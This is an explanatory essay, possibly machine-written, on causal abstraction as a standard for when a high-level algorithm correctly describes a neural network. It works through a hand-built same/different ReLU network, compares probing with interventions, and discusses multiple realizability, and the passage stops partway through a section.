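# When a high-level causal story correctly describes a neural network

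## The question, and a small network to try it on

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step is carried out by a neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives mostly right answers, but nobody decides what the neurons in the middle layers should stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out afterwards. They measure activations, change them, and propose algorithms that the network might be carrying out. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a proposal is correct.

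Anyone with a copy of a neural network has its weights, and can compute what every neuron does on any input, or what would happen if some neuron took a different value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in that sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They still can't explain in terms they understand why it does what it does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) similarly argues that writing out a language model as one giant composite function would describe it completely but be useless for explaining what it did in a particular case.

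Philosophers and psychologists had this argument about brains much earlier. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what work would remain if scientists could record and alter brain activity with unlimited precision. Writers from Hilary Putnam to David Marr thought most of it would, because good explanations of thought are higher-level descriptions of computations and representations. Such access is hypothetical for brains but normal for neural networks, where the only limit is computing time.

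So people tell shorter stories. A person can keep in mind a story like "It checks whether the two items match, then compares the results" and use it to guess what the network will do next. But plausible stories are easy to make up, and a story can be easy to follow while having nothing to do with what happens inside the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) worry in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. People need a standard that can rule out wrong stories.

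### Putting the story and the network in the same form

A story and a network are easier to compare when both are expressed as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network is already a causal model, which we call the low-level model. Its variables are the activations, and its rules are the weighted sums and fixed functions. The high-level model is the story, written as a few variables that a person can interpret.

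An intervention sets a variable to some value, overriding the rule that normally computes it. Everything downstream then runs as usual. On the "interventionist" view that Millière and Buckner describe, saying that X directly causes Y means that some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A correlation between X and Y isn't enough to show this.

The last ingredient is an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from that part. Without an alignment, the claim that "the network checks whether the two items match" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify which neurons to look at.

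### Same or different

Much of this literature uses a puzzle from animal psychology that David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) also holds in the second. The correct answer is "yes" for two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs, and "no" for one of each. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, while pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers argued that the task needs a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would never generalise on it properly. When networks did, the next question was whether they had learned the symbolic algorithm or something else.

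Suppose each object is just a 0 or a 1, so that the input is four binary numbers, x1 to x4. The high-level model has three further variables:

- B1 is 1 if x1 and x2 are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if x3 and x4 are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 ("yes") if B1 and B2 are equal, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

For the low-level model, Geiger and colleagues give a network in their essay that they built by hand. Its fixed function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Calling the first-layer units h, the second-layer units g and the output y, the whole network is:

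- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

An output of at most 0 counts as "yes", and anything above 0 counts as "no".

For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), where both pairs differ, the first layer gives h = (1, 0, 0, 1). In the second layer, g1 and g2 are both ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, while g3 and g4 are both 1. The output is ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which means "yes", the correct answer.

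Changing one digit gives (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The first layer is h = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the second is g = (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is just above 0, so the answer is "no", which is also correct.

The sum h1 + h2 is p, the absolute difference between x1 and x2, and h3 + h4 is q, the absolute difference between x3 and x4. Then g1 + g2 equals |p − q|, and the output is ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). For binary inputs, the first term is positive only when one pair matches and the other doesn't, so it would be enough by itself. The second term is needed for richer objects, where two mismatched pairs can differ by different amounts and |p − q| alone would wrongly give a "no". Its weight must be slightly less than 1, because at exactly 1 the expression inside the ReLU could never be positive and the network would output "yes" to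 everything.

The two 0.99 weights must be negative, but at least one circulating copy of the essay prints them as +0.99. With positive weights, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which means "no" when the answer should be "yes". Geiger and colleagues work through a larger version of the same network in *Causal Abstraction*, and their formula subtracts both terms. The code in Geiger's companion notebook, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, uses −0.999999 and gets all 100,000 of its generated examples right.

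The alignment assigns B1 to the units h1 and h2, with the rule "B1 is 1 if the two activations are equal". Both units are 0 when the pair matches; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. It assigns B2 to h3 and h4 in the same way, and C to y. Nothing in the high-level model corresponds to the second layer, which is fine because a short description has to leave something out.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. They tend to use distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in several concepts. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. When researchers trained a network on the same/different task instead of building one, they could not find groups of neurons that played the parts of B1 and B2. The structure appeared only after they rotated the layer into new coordinates. The hand-built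 network is useful because it lets us examine the main question without this difficulty.

### Why matching outputs are not enough

The simplest standard would be to accept any story that gives the same outputs as the network, but several different stories meet it. The story above matches the network on all sixteen possible inputs. So does "count the 1s and check for an even total", because with binary inputs the right answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. A story that compares item 1 with item 3, and item 2 with item 4, also matches, although it doesn't use either of the original pairs. Nobody could choose between these three stories from the inputs and outputs alone.

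This is an old point in cognitive science. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) restates it using a distinction from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture.

The evidence suggests that this worry is practical as well as philosophical, because networks with the same behaviour often work differently inside. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model, identical except for the random seed. The aim was to find the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that carried the answer to a particular task. That set contained one head in one run and five in another. The two runs had accuracies of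 99% and 97%, so their behaviour gave little hint of the difference.

He and colleagues also constructed a small recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a one-way chain of units with exactly the same input–output behaviour at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

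Internal differences can matter even when networks produce the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinear activation, and finds that solutions with the same input–output mapping can differ in their internal representations. They can also differ in how sensitive they are to noise and in what a simple readout can recover from them.

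### Why decodable information is not enough

If the story has a variable for "pair 1 matches", the natural response is to look for that information inside the network. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable.

This is a better test than matching outputs, but a variable can pass it even if the network never uses that variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in their essay that shows the problem. One variable, D1, computes whether the first pair matches. A second variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. The circuit is always right, and D1 always holds the correct value of B1, so a probe would find it with perfect accuracy. But nothing reads D1, so deleting it leaves the output the same on every input.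 Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it.

Real networks can contain information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. The model holds a separate vector of activations for each patch of the picture. In the final layers, a probe on the patches containing shapes could recover the total count more than 90% of the time, but replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse, but the same kind of replacement could flip the answer from one to two. The experiment used one model and twenty pairs of images, so it is weak evidence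 of how common the mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the answer is, but it shows that the mismatch can go both ways.

Language models show something similar. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model gave the wrong answer, but a probe on its final layer could recover the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

A successful probe is a reasonable hint about where to look, but it can't show that the network uses what the probe found. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for true and false statements and split a language model's activations into thousands of component features. They listed the hundred features that the probe weighted most and the hundred to which the model's True/False output was most sensitive. The lists shared 12 features, where chance would give less than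 one. Removing features that were high on both rankings flipped the model's output on about 10% of statements, compared with 6% for an equal number that only the probe favoured and 1% for random ones.

The hand-built network has a trap of this kind too. The second-layer unit g3 equals p, so it is 0 whenever the first pair matches and 1 whenever it doesn't. Anyone with a probe would happily label it "B1". To test the label, flip g3 to its other value, leave the other second-layer units alone, and compare the result with what the story gives when B1 flips:

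| Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Network's output | Network's output after flipping g3 | Story's output after flipping B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | yes | yes | no |
| same | different | no | yes | yes |
| different | same | no | no | yes |
| different | different | yes | yes | no |

They agree in one of four cases. Unlike D1, g3 feeds the output. But the relation in the first pair also reaches the output through g1 and g2, so even though decodability is perfect, changing g3 changes only part of what B1 is supposed to control.

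### Responding alike to interventions

In addition to matching outputs and readable variables, the stronger standard requires that an intervention on a variable in the story and the corresponding intervention on the neurons aligned with it have matching results. Causal abstraction is the exact version of this requirement.

On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs differ and the network outputs "yes". If we set B1 to 1 in the story, as though the first pair matched, B2 is still 0, so C becomes 0, a "no". The corresponding change in the network is to set h1 and h2 to 0, the values they take for a matching pair. The first layer is then (0, 0, 0, 1), as it was for the input (1, 1, 0, 1), and the output is again 0.01, a "no". The story and the network also agree when we make this change on any of the other inputs, or change B2 instead, because the later layers depend only on the sums h1 + h2 and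 h3 + h4. In the circuit with the idle variable, the corresponding change is to set D1 to "same", and the output stays at "yes".

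## Exact agreement between interventions at two levels

Causal abstraction holds when two procedures always give the same state of the high-level causal story. One is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the story's terms. The other is to translate the intervention first and then run the story with it. An exact definition requires two translation rules, one for states and one for interventions, and the rule for interventions has caused most of the difficulty.

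### The condition, step by step

We call the network L and the story H. A state of either one assigns a value to each of its variables. For the small same/different network, a state is a list of thirteen numbers: the four inputs, the four h units, the four g units and the output y. A state of the story has seven values: the four inputs, B1, B2 and C.

Solve(L) is the state in which every variable has the value its rule gives it. Activations in this network only flow forwards, so running the network computes Solve(L). Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input units from outside.

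The translation rules are two functions:

- τ (tau) maps network states to story states. Here it copies the inputs, applies the alignment's rules to get B1, B2 and C (B1 is 1 if h1 = h2, for instance), and ignores the g units.
- ω (omega) maps network interventions to story interventions. For example, it turns "set h1 to 0 and h2 to 1" into "set B1 to 0".

The condition is that, for every allowed intervention i:

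τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i))

Take the input (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match. Give h1 and h2 the values 0 and 1, which they would have if the first pair were (0, 1). Running the network gives h = (0, 1, 0, 0), g = (1, 0, 1, 0) and y = 0.01, and τ turns this into B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. Now go the other way. Start the story with the same inputs and B1 set to 0. B2 comes out as 1, and C as 0 because B1 and B2 differ. All seven values agree. (They all have to, so a story that got C right and B2 wrong would fail.)

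This works for any replacement values that come from another input, which can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1).

The condition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), who call H an exact transformation of L when it holds, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their models include chance, so they compare probability distributions instead of the single states compared above. They also require that ω map at least one intervention on L to each intervention in the story. Otherwise, the story would make predictions about interventions that have no counterpart in L.

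Their example of failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease and tested with diets. Some trials found that raising the total made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can change the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart, so no causal story that includes only the total can match both.

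Adding variables together is sometimes valid, though. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a story about averages is exact for a linear system in which every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes, so it makes no difference which cause changes. The proof allows only interventions that set all the causes together, all the outcomes together, or both.

### Why ω must preserve order

One intervention contains another if it sets at least the same units, and to the same values. For example, setting all four h units contains setting only h1 and h2, provided that h1 and h2 get the same values both times. ω preserves order if, whenever one intervention on the network contains another, the corresponding interventions in the story are related in the same way.

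Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of what goes wrong without this, even though the condition already compares every intervention with its counterpart. In both, the lower model has variables X1, X2 and X3, where X3 is X1 + X2 plus noise, and the high-level story has only the sum Y1 = X1 + X2 and the result Y2 = X3.

In one example, X2 always equals −X1 when nobody intervenes, so their sum is always 0, as it would be in a high-level model with Y1 set to 0. Setting X2 to 0 lets the sum vary with X1, as it would in the high-level model without interventions. All the distributions therefore match if ω maps "do nothing" to "set Y1 to 0" and "set X2 to 0" to "do nothing". But this translation is absurd, because it treats an untouched system as one that somebody has intervened on.

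Requiring that doing nothing maps to doing nothing isn't enough, as the other example shows. In it, X1 is always 1 and X2 varies. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, so it corresponds to setting Y1 to 1, while setting both X1 and X2 to 0 corresponds to setting Y1 to 0. In the lower model, a person can set X2 to 0 and then also set X1 to 0, but in the story they would have to undo the first intervention before making the second. Requiring ω to preserve order rules out both examples.

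### How the definition became stricter

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued that exact transformation still allows pairs of models that nobody would say describe the same thing. They tightened the definition in stages, each motivated by a counterexample.

Any two models, such as one of the weather and one of a chess game, can be exact transformations of each other if each assigns probability 1 to a single situation and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. τ then maps every state of the weather to the one state that the chess game is in, and a similar map goes in the other direction. This is possible because the probabilities rule out every situation that could have exposed a difference. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the agreement to hold whatever the probabilities are, and call the result a uniform transformation. For a neural network with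 no randomness, this amounts to agreement on each input separately.

That still leaves too much freedom in ω. Suppose that in one model X2 copies X1, and the only allowed interventions set X1. In another model, X1 and X2 are causally unrelated, and the only allowed interventions set both variables to the same value. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω translate "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1". Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 in only one of them. This happens because ω adds an intervention on X2 that hides the missing causal link.

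Their remedy is to derive ω from τ instead of choosing it by hand. For a given network intervention, τ is used to translate every network state consistent with it. If the results are exactly the story states consistent with some story intervention, that story intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise, the network intervention has no counterpart. In the small network, setting h1 and h2 to 0 leaves everything else open. The translated states are all the story states in which B1 is 1, so the counterpart is "set B1 to 1".

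A further counterexample adds to the story a switch that has no basis in the lower model. The story behaves correctly when the switch is on and arbitrarily when it is off. If τ always translates to "on", the arbitrary behavior never shows up. Requiring τ to reach every state of the story excludes this case. Beckers and Halpern call a relation that meets these requirements a τ-abstraction. They used it again with Eberhardt in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which describes exact transformation as "arguably too flexible". *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also avoids a separately chosen ω, but does so by building a framework in which one map determines both translations.

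τ-abstraction lets the modeller leave out some of the story's interventions. Strong abstraction doesn't: every intervention that the story makes possible must have a counterpart below. This seems a natural thing to want of a story about a network. If the story has a variable B1, there should be some way to set it.

But strong abstraction can also be too strict. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black and white pixels, and a story whose two variables are the numbers of black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. No intervention on the pixels fixes one count and leaves the other free to take any value, so the story is a τ-abstraction but not a strong one.

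Constructive abstraction is the special case of strong abstraction in which each story variable has its own separate group of low-level variables, with one group left over for everything the story ignores. The alignment for the small network has this form, with the g units left over. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction and says it is particularly useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can hold only if those conditions exclude them.

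### Which interventions the claim covers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. Its definition of a causal model includes a list of admissible interventions, and the small network shows why that list matters.

Setting h1 and h2 both to 1 creates a state that no input can produce, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. The two activations are equal, so the alignment maps them to "same". But the later layers use the sum of h1 and h2, which is now 2. If the second pair matches, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a "no", where the story gives "yes". If the second pair differs, the expression inside the last ReLU is 1 − 2.97, so the output is 0, a "yes", where the story gives "no". The network behaves as if the first pair were different, so it disagrees with the story on all sixteen inputs.

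Replacing the reading rule with "B1 is 1 only if both activations are 0" fixes the setting (1, 1) but not the general problem. If h1 is set to 0.001 and h2 to 0 on an input whose second pair differs, the new rule counts both pairs as different, so the story gives "yes". The network computes 0.999 − 0.99099, about 0.008, and outputs "no". The same mismatch occurs whenever one pair's sum is positive and the other's is more than 199 times as large.

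Changing only half of a group causes a different problem. Suppose we set h1 to 0 on the input (1, 0, 0, 1) and leave h2 alone. By the rule for deriving ω, this intervention corresponds to doing nothing, because h2 could still equal h1 or differ from it, so the intervention does not determine B1. But h2 is 0 on this input, so the two units become equal and the output changes from "yes" to "no".

Beckers and Halpern give an example with the same structure, where the lower model contains an object's mass, speed and height, and the story contains its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so it translates to no intervention on the story, even though changing the mass changes both energies. To solve this, they disallow interventions on the mass alone.

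In their essay, Geiger and colleagues similarly limit neural network interventions to those that set whole groups. They also say that constructive abstraction needs interventions "constrained by what actually happens in the model" when it runs on its inputs. Taken literally, their rule for B1 also gives a reading for (1, 1), so it must be restricted to the three settings that inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues allow this in *Causal Abstraction* by letting τ be undefined for some states, whereas Beckers and Halpern required a reading for every setting of every group.

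So the story matches the small network under interventions that set a whole group to values that some input produces, but the claim would be false for a larger set of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues say that the transformations in their own theorems would also stop being exact if more interventions were allowed. A claim that a network implements some algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the interventions it covers. Anyone who intervenes on activations in ways outside that set, for instance to steer a model, can't rely on the story to predict what will happen.

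### Variables spread across several neurons

Constructive abstraction needs a separate group of neurons for each high-level variable, and trained networks often don't have such groups. Geiger and colleagues extend the definition to cover this case. They illustrate it with a network that computes "x1 and x2" using two middle neurons, Y1 and Y2, which store the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. The output is 1 when 1.28·Y1 + 0.60·Y2 equals 2 (weights rounded).

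| x1 | x2 | Y1 | Y2 | 1.28·Y1 + 0.60·Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |

Neither neuron stores x1 by itself. Suppose we treat Y1 as storing x1. We run the network on (0, 1) but set Y1 to 1.28, its value on the input (1, 1). If Y1 stored x1, the output would be 1. But the weighted sum is about 2.20, so the output stays at 0.

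The remedy is to describe the network in different coordinates before assigning variables to it. A bijective translation τ pairs every state in the old description with exactly one state in the new one, so no information is lost. Rotating Y1 and Y2 back by 20 degrees is one example. The new coordinates are x1 and x2, and the output is 1 only when they add up to 2. Changing the first coordinate from 0 to 1 on the input (0, 1) moves the neurons from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60), and the output becomes 1, as it should.

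The interventions described so far are "hard", which means that they hold a variable at a constant. A "soft" intervention gives the variable a new rule instead. Setting one tilted coordinate requires something more general. We rotate the values that Y1 and Y2 would normally have, overwrite one coordinate, and rotate back. If the first coordinate is set to 0, then Y1 becomes 0.34 times x2 and Y2 becomes 0.94 times x2. Both neurons still depend on the input, and their new rules depend on the old ones. Geiger and colleagues call an operation that takes old mechanisms and returns new ones an interventional.

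With no further limits, an interventional could turn a network into any other network with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the operations to combine in the way that hard interventions do:

- If two operations target different variables, their order makes no difference.
- If two operations target the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one.

They call a set of operations with this structure an intervention algebra. "Make the third digit of this number a 7" qualifies, together with the similar operations for other digits. All the digits belong to one variable, but these operations in effect treat each digit as a variable of its own. "Flip the value that this variable would have had" doesn't qualify, because flipping twice restores the original value, whereas setting a variable to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once.

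The two laws are enough to make this idea precise. They let us reduce any sequence of operations to the last one on each target, arranged in a standard order. The result is a list of settings, like a hard intervention on some set of variables. Geiger and colleagues also prove that a bijective translation always gives an exact transformation, with an ω that follows from τ. To handle distributed variables, a researcher can first translate the network and then look for a constructive abstraction of the translated network.

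Their essay also contains a troubling example, which uses the circuit where D1 is idle and D2 alone supplies the answer. Geiger and colleagues translate this circuit by renaming D1 as B1 and replacing D2 with a new variable, B2, which is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. The translation loses no information, since B1 and B2 together determine D2. But B2 indicates whether the second pair matches, and the output is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal, so the translated circuit is the same/different story.

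That seems wrong, because nothing in the original circuit reads D1. But the operation that counts as setting B1 to 1 both holds D1 at 1 and rewires D2 to compare only x3 and x4, and the effect comes entirely from the rewiring. The operation obeys both laws, so the definition accepts it. Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to say that this circuit implements the story. They treat abstraction after translation as necessary for implementing an algorithm, but don't call it sufficient. If any bijection is allowed, the condition becomes much too easy to meet.

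### When the test becomes circular

A more basic worry is how to decide which operations count as interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) introduces it with a dialogue. Omar has measured two related quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. If she is right, setting B to 5 should leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar tries something, and B does not settle at 5. Sofia says he hasn't made the intervention. He tries again, and B is 5 but A is stuck at 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. On the third attempt, A keeps its old distribution, and Sofia concludes that her model was right.

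Sofia would have rejected any result that went against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an operation counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Then every causal model that fits the passive observations passes every test.

It is harder to avoid this than it sounds. They list five requirements for deciding which operation is which intervention. The most basic is that the operation must do what the intervention specifies to the variables it targets, so that "set B to 5" really leaves B at 5. The trouble comes from the other four:

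- An operation that has exactly the effect the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No operation counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an operation counts does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An operation that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count.

Each of these four looks reasonable, but together they imply Sofia's rule for every operation that has any effect, so at least one has to be dropped. One option is to accept only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes, even if some other kind would make the model fit. The model based on total cholesterol can then fail, as it should. In the simplified version, raising LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by 1 and the heart disease score by 2, but the model predicts that the score will rise by only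 0.5.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to causal abstraction. ω specifies which low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one, but we still need to specify which physical operations count as the low-level interventions. If we use a still lower-level model to do that, the same question arises for that model. They accept that neural networks are an exception. A network is a causal model because someone built it as one, and the meaning of setting a neuron to 0.3 seems clear.

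They also argue that τ-abstraction can turn a valid model into an invalid one. Take a variable that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and describe it with two binary digits. Setting the variable to 1 makes both digits 0. Someone who looks only at the second digit might call this "setting the second digit to 0" and wrongly expect the first to stay random. This objection seems weaker to me than the regress. The ω derived from τ translates the intervention as setting both digits, which gives the correct prediction. The mistake appears only when someone ignores ω and infers the intervention from part of its effect.

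The exception for neural networks covers neurons, but the disputes are mostly about variables such as B1. The alignment determines which operation counts as setting B1, so a researcher who adjusts the alignment until the outputs match risks repeating Sofia's mistake. The laws for interventionals help a little, because researchers can check them without looking at the story's predictions, but they aren't enough, since the rewired circuit satisfies them.

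The setting (1, 1) gave the wrong result in the small network, but there is an independent reason to exclude it, which is that no input produces two 1s. Anyone can work this out from the first layer alone, before running the rest of the network or consulting the story. If the only reason for leaving out an intervention is that it gave the wrong answer, the mismatch should count against the story.

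## One high-level state, many low-level states

In the hand-built network, "the first pair is different" covers two states of the neurons. The units h1 and h2 are (1, 0) when the first item is larger and (0, 1) when the second is, and τ maps both to B1 = 0. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability when many low-level states can produce, or "realize", one high-level state. Since the 1960s, some have used it to argue that high-level explanations are indispensable, and others to argue that such explanations don't describe anything real. For a network, much of the disagreement depends on whether the low-level states behind one high-level value all have the same effects, which anyone can calculate.

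### Octopuses, jade and cigarettes

Putnam made the original case in 1967, using pain as his example. If pain were a particular state of the human brain, an octopus could feel pain only if its brain could be in that state too, and octopus brains are very unlike ours. Putnam concluded that pain is a functional state, which means that a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. A law of economics about money applies to dollars, cheques and strings of shell beads, which have nothing physical in common. A physicist could translate "money" only as a long list of alternatives, and the list would lose the pattern that made the law worth stating. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, and denied only that the types economists talk about match up with types in physics.

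In 1992, Jaegwon Kim used the same fact to argue against high-level sciences. "Jade" is a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we have seen thousands of green samples of jade, and they all turn out to be jadeite. They support the claim that jadeite is green, but not the claim that jade is green, because they are no evidence about nephrite. Kim argued that the same problem arises for pain if its realizers are as varied as Putnam and Fodor said. On his view, physically different states have different causal powers, so findings about human pain would not be evidence about octopus pain, and each could have its own science but there could be no science of pain in general.

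Treating jadeite and nephrite as one material, jade, works for predicting some effects but not others. Jadeite is denser than nephrite, so in some liquids jadeite sinks and nephrite floats, and dropping in a piece of jade has no single result. But both minerals are tough enough to carve into thin shapes, so a carver who only needs to know that can ignore the difference.

Elliott Sober (1999) raised a different objection, using the example of smoking. Cigarettes contain various carcinogens, so "smoking" has many realizers. In any one patient, though, particular chemicals caused the cancer, and naming them explains it. Some people may not want that much detail, but Sober considered this a matter of taste and said that, at worst, the chemical explanation "explains too much".

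Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Putnam and Fodor were asking about types of outcome, not single cases, because multiple realization only shows up when we compare cases. The analogous question in medicine is about lung cancer across a population, not in one patient. A single carcinogen explains too little of this, because removing it would prevent only the cancers it causes, while stopping smoking would prevent most lung cancers. Ross calls this the scope of a cause's control, and connects it to what Stephen Yablo called proportionality, the fit between a cause's level of detail and its effect.

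Ross doubts that anyone knows what it would mean to intervene on a list of carcinogens, "this chemical or that one or that one". A list also doesn't explain why such different things have the same effect. Sometimes the explanation is a later step in the causal chain, not a higher-level description. Somewhere between 75 and 300 gene mutations can cause the eye disease retinitis pigmentosa, and they have no obvious higher-level description in common. But they all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, which biologists call a final common pathway. So Ross thinks the best level for an explanation is the one where the shared cause is found, which isn't always a higher level.

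Sober and Ross are both right about the hand-built network. The list of activations fully explains why it gave "no" on the input (1, 0, 1, 1). But "because h1 was 1" doesn't fully explain why it gives "no" whenever the first pair differs and the second matches, since that covers only half the cases. The network also has a final common pathway, the sum h1 + h2, which is why (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect.

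### When "set the variable to v" has a definite result

The condition for exact agreement already includes a requirement about realizers. Let r and r′ be two allowed settings of the neurons aligned with a variable V, and suppose τ reads both as the value v. Through ω, both settings correspond to the same intervention on the story, "set V to v". The story has one result for that intervention, so the network must give the same result both times, once τ has translated it:

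τ(Solve(L under r)) = τ(Solve(L under r′))

This must hold for every input and every allowed setting of the other groups. If it fails, "set V to v" has no definite result. Later neurons may have different values in the two runs, as long as τ maps them to the same high-level values.

The setting (1, 1) breaks the requirement because the original reading rule counts it as "same" but it acts as "different". But meeting the requirement isn't enough. The idle variable D1 meets it trivially, because no setting of D1 affects the output.

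Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), studied what happens when the requirement fails. Like Rubenstein and colleagues, they used total cholesterol as their example, but they invented probabilities that make the problem easy to see. HDL and LDL can each be low or high, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
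|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. That makes the overall rate of heart disease about 48%. A doctor who sets a patient's total to medium could therefore reduce the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how they do it.

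Ordinary observation would not reveal this. About 61% of people whose total cholesterol is already medium have heart disease, but that figure is an average over two groups, and no one in either group has a 61% risk. The average is high only because nearly three-quarters of these people have high LDL instead of high HDL.

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to report the effect of setting the total to medium. We could give the whole range, say "can't tell", or put probabilities on the different ways of setting it. We could also give one number without any warning, which they call misleading. A randomised trial would produce that kind of answer, because nothing in its results would show that a different drug might have had the opposite effect. Someone experimenting on a network can make the same mistake. If they only set B1 to "different" by using (1, 0), they learn nothing about (0,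 1).

In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on the total, with a 10% chance when it is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high. Setting the total to medium now gives a 30% chance of heart disease, however much of the total is HDL. But high HDL also raises the chance of another illness, "Disease 1", from 20% to 90%, so the effect of the same intervention on that illness is still ambiguous. A variable that works in a story about one effect can become ambiguous when we add another effect. B1 would have this problem if the hand-built network had a second output that indicated which item in the first pair was larger. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) would affect that output differently, so the story would need a finer variable that distinguishes them.

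Spirtes and Scheines also point out that the second version relies on two probabilities being exactly equal. Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that such coincidences don't happen. The hand-built network has a similar coincidence because it gives h1 and h2 exactly equal weights, which training would rarely produce.

τ can map slightly different neuron values to the same high-level value. Suppose the second layer multiplied h2 by 1.1 instead of 1. When the first pair is (0, 1) and the second pair matches, the output becomes 0.011 instead of 0.01, which is still a "no". When the second pair differs, the expression inside the last ReLU becomes −1.979 instead of −1.98, so the output is still 0, a "yes". The two realizers of "different" therefore still have identical effects in the story, even though their effects on the neurons now differ.

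### Whether the neurons leave B1 anything to do

Another objection applies even if all the realizers act alike. The activations of h1 and h2, together with the later weights and the rest of the input, already determine the output, so it is hard to see how B1 could cause anything.

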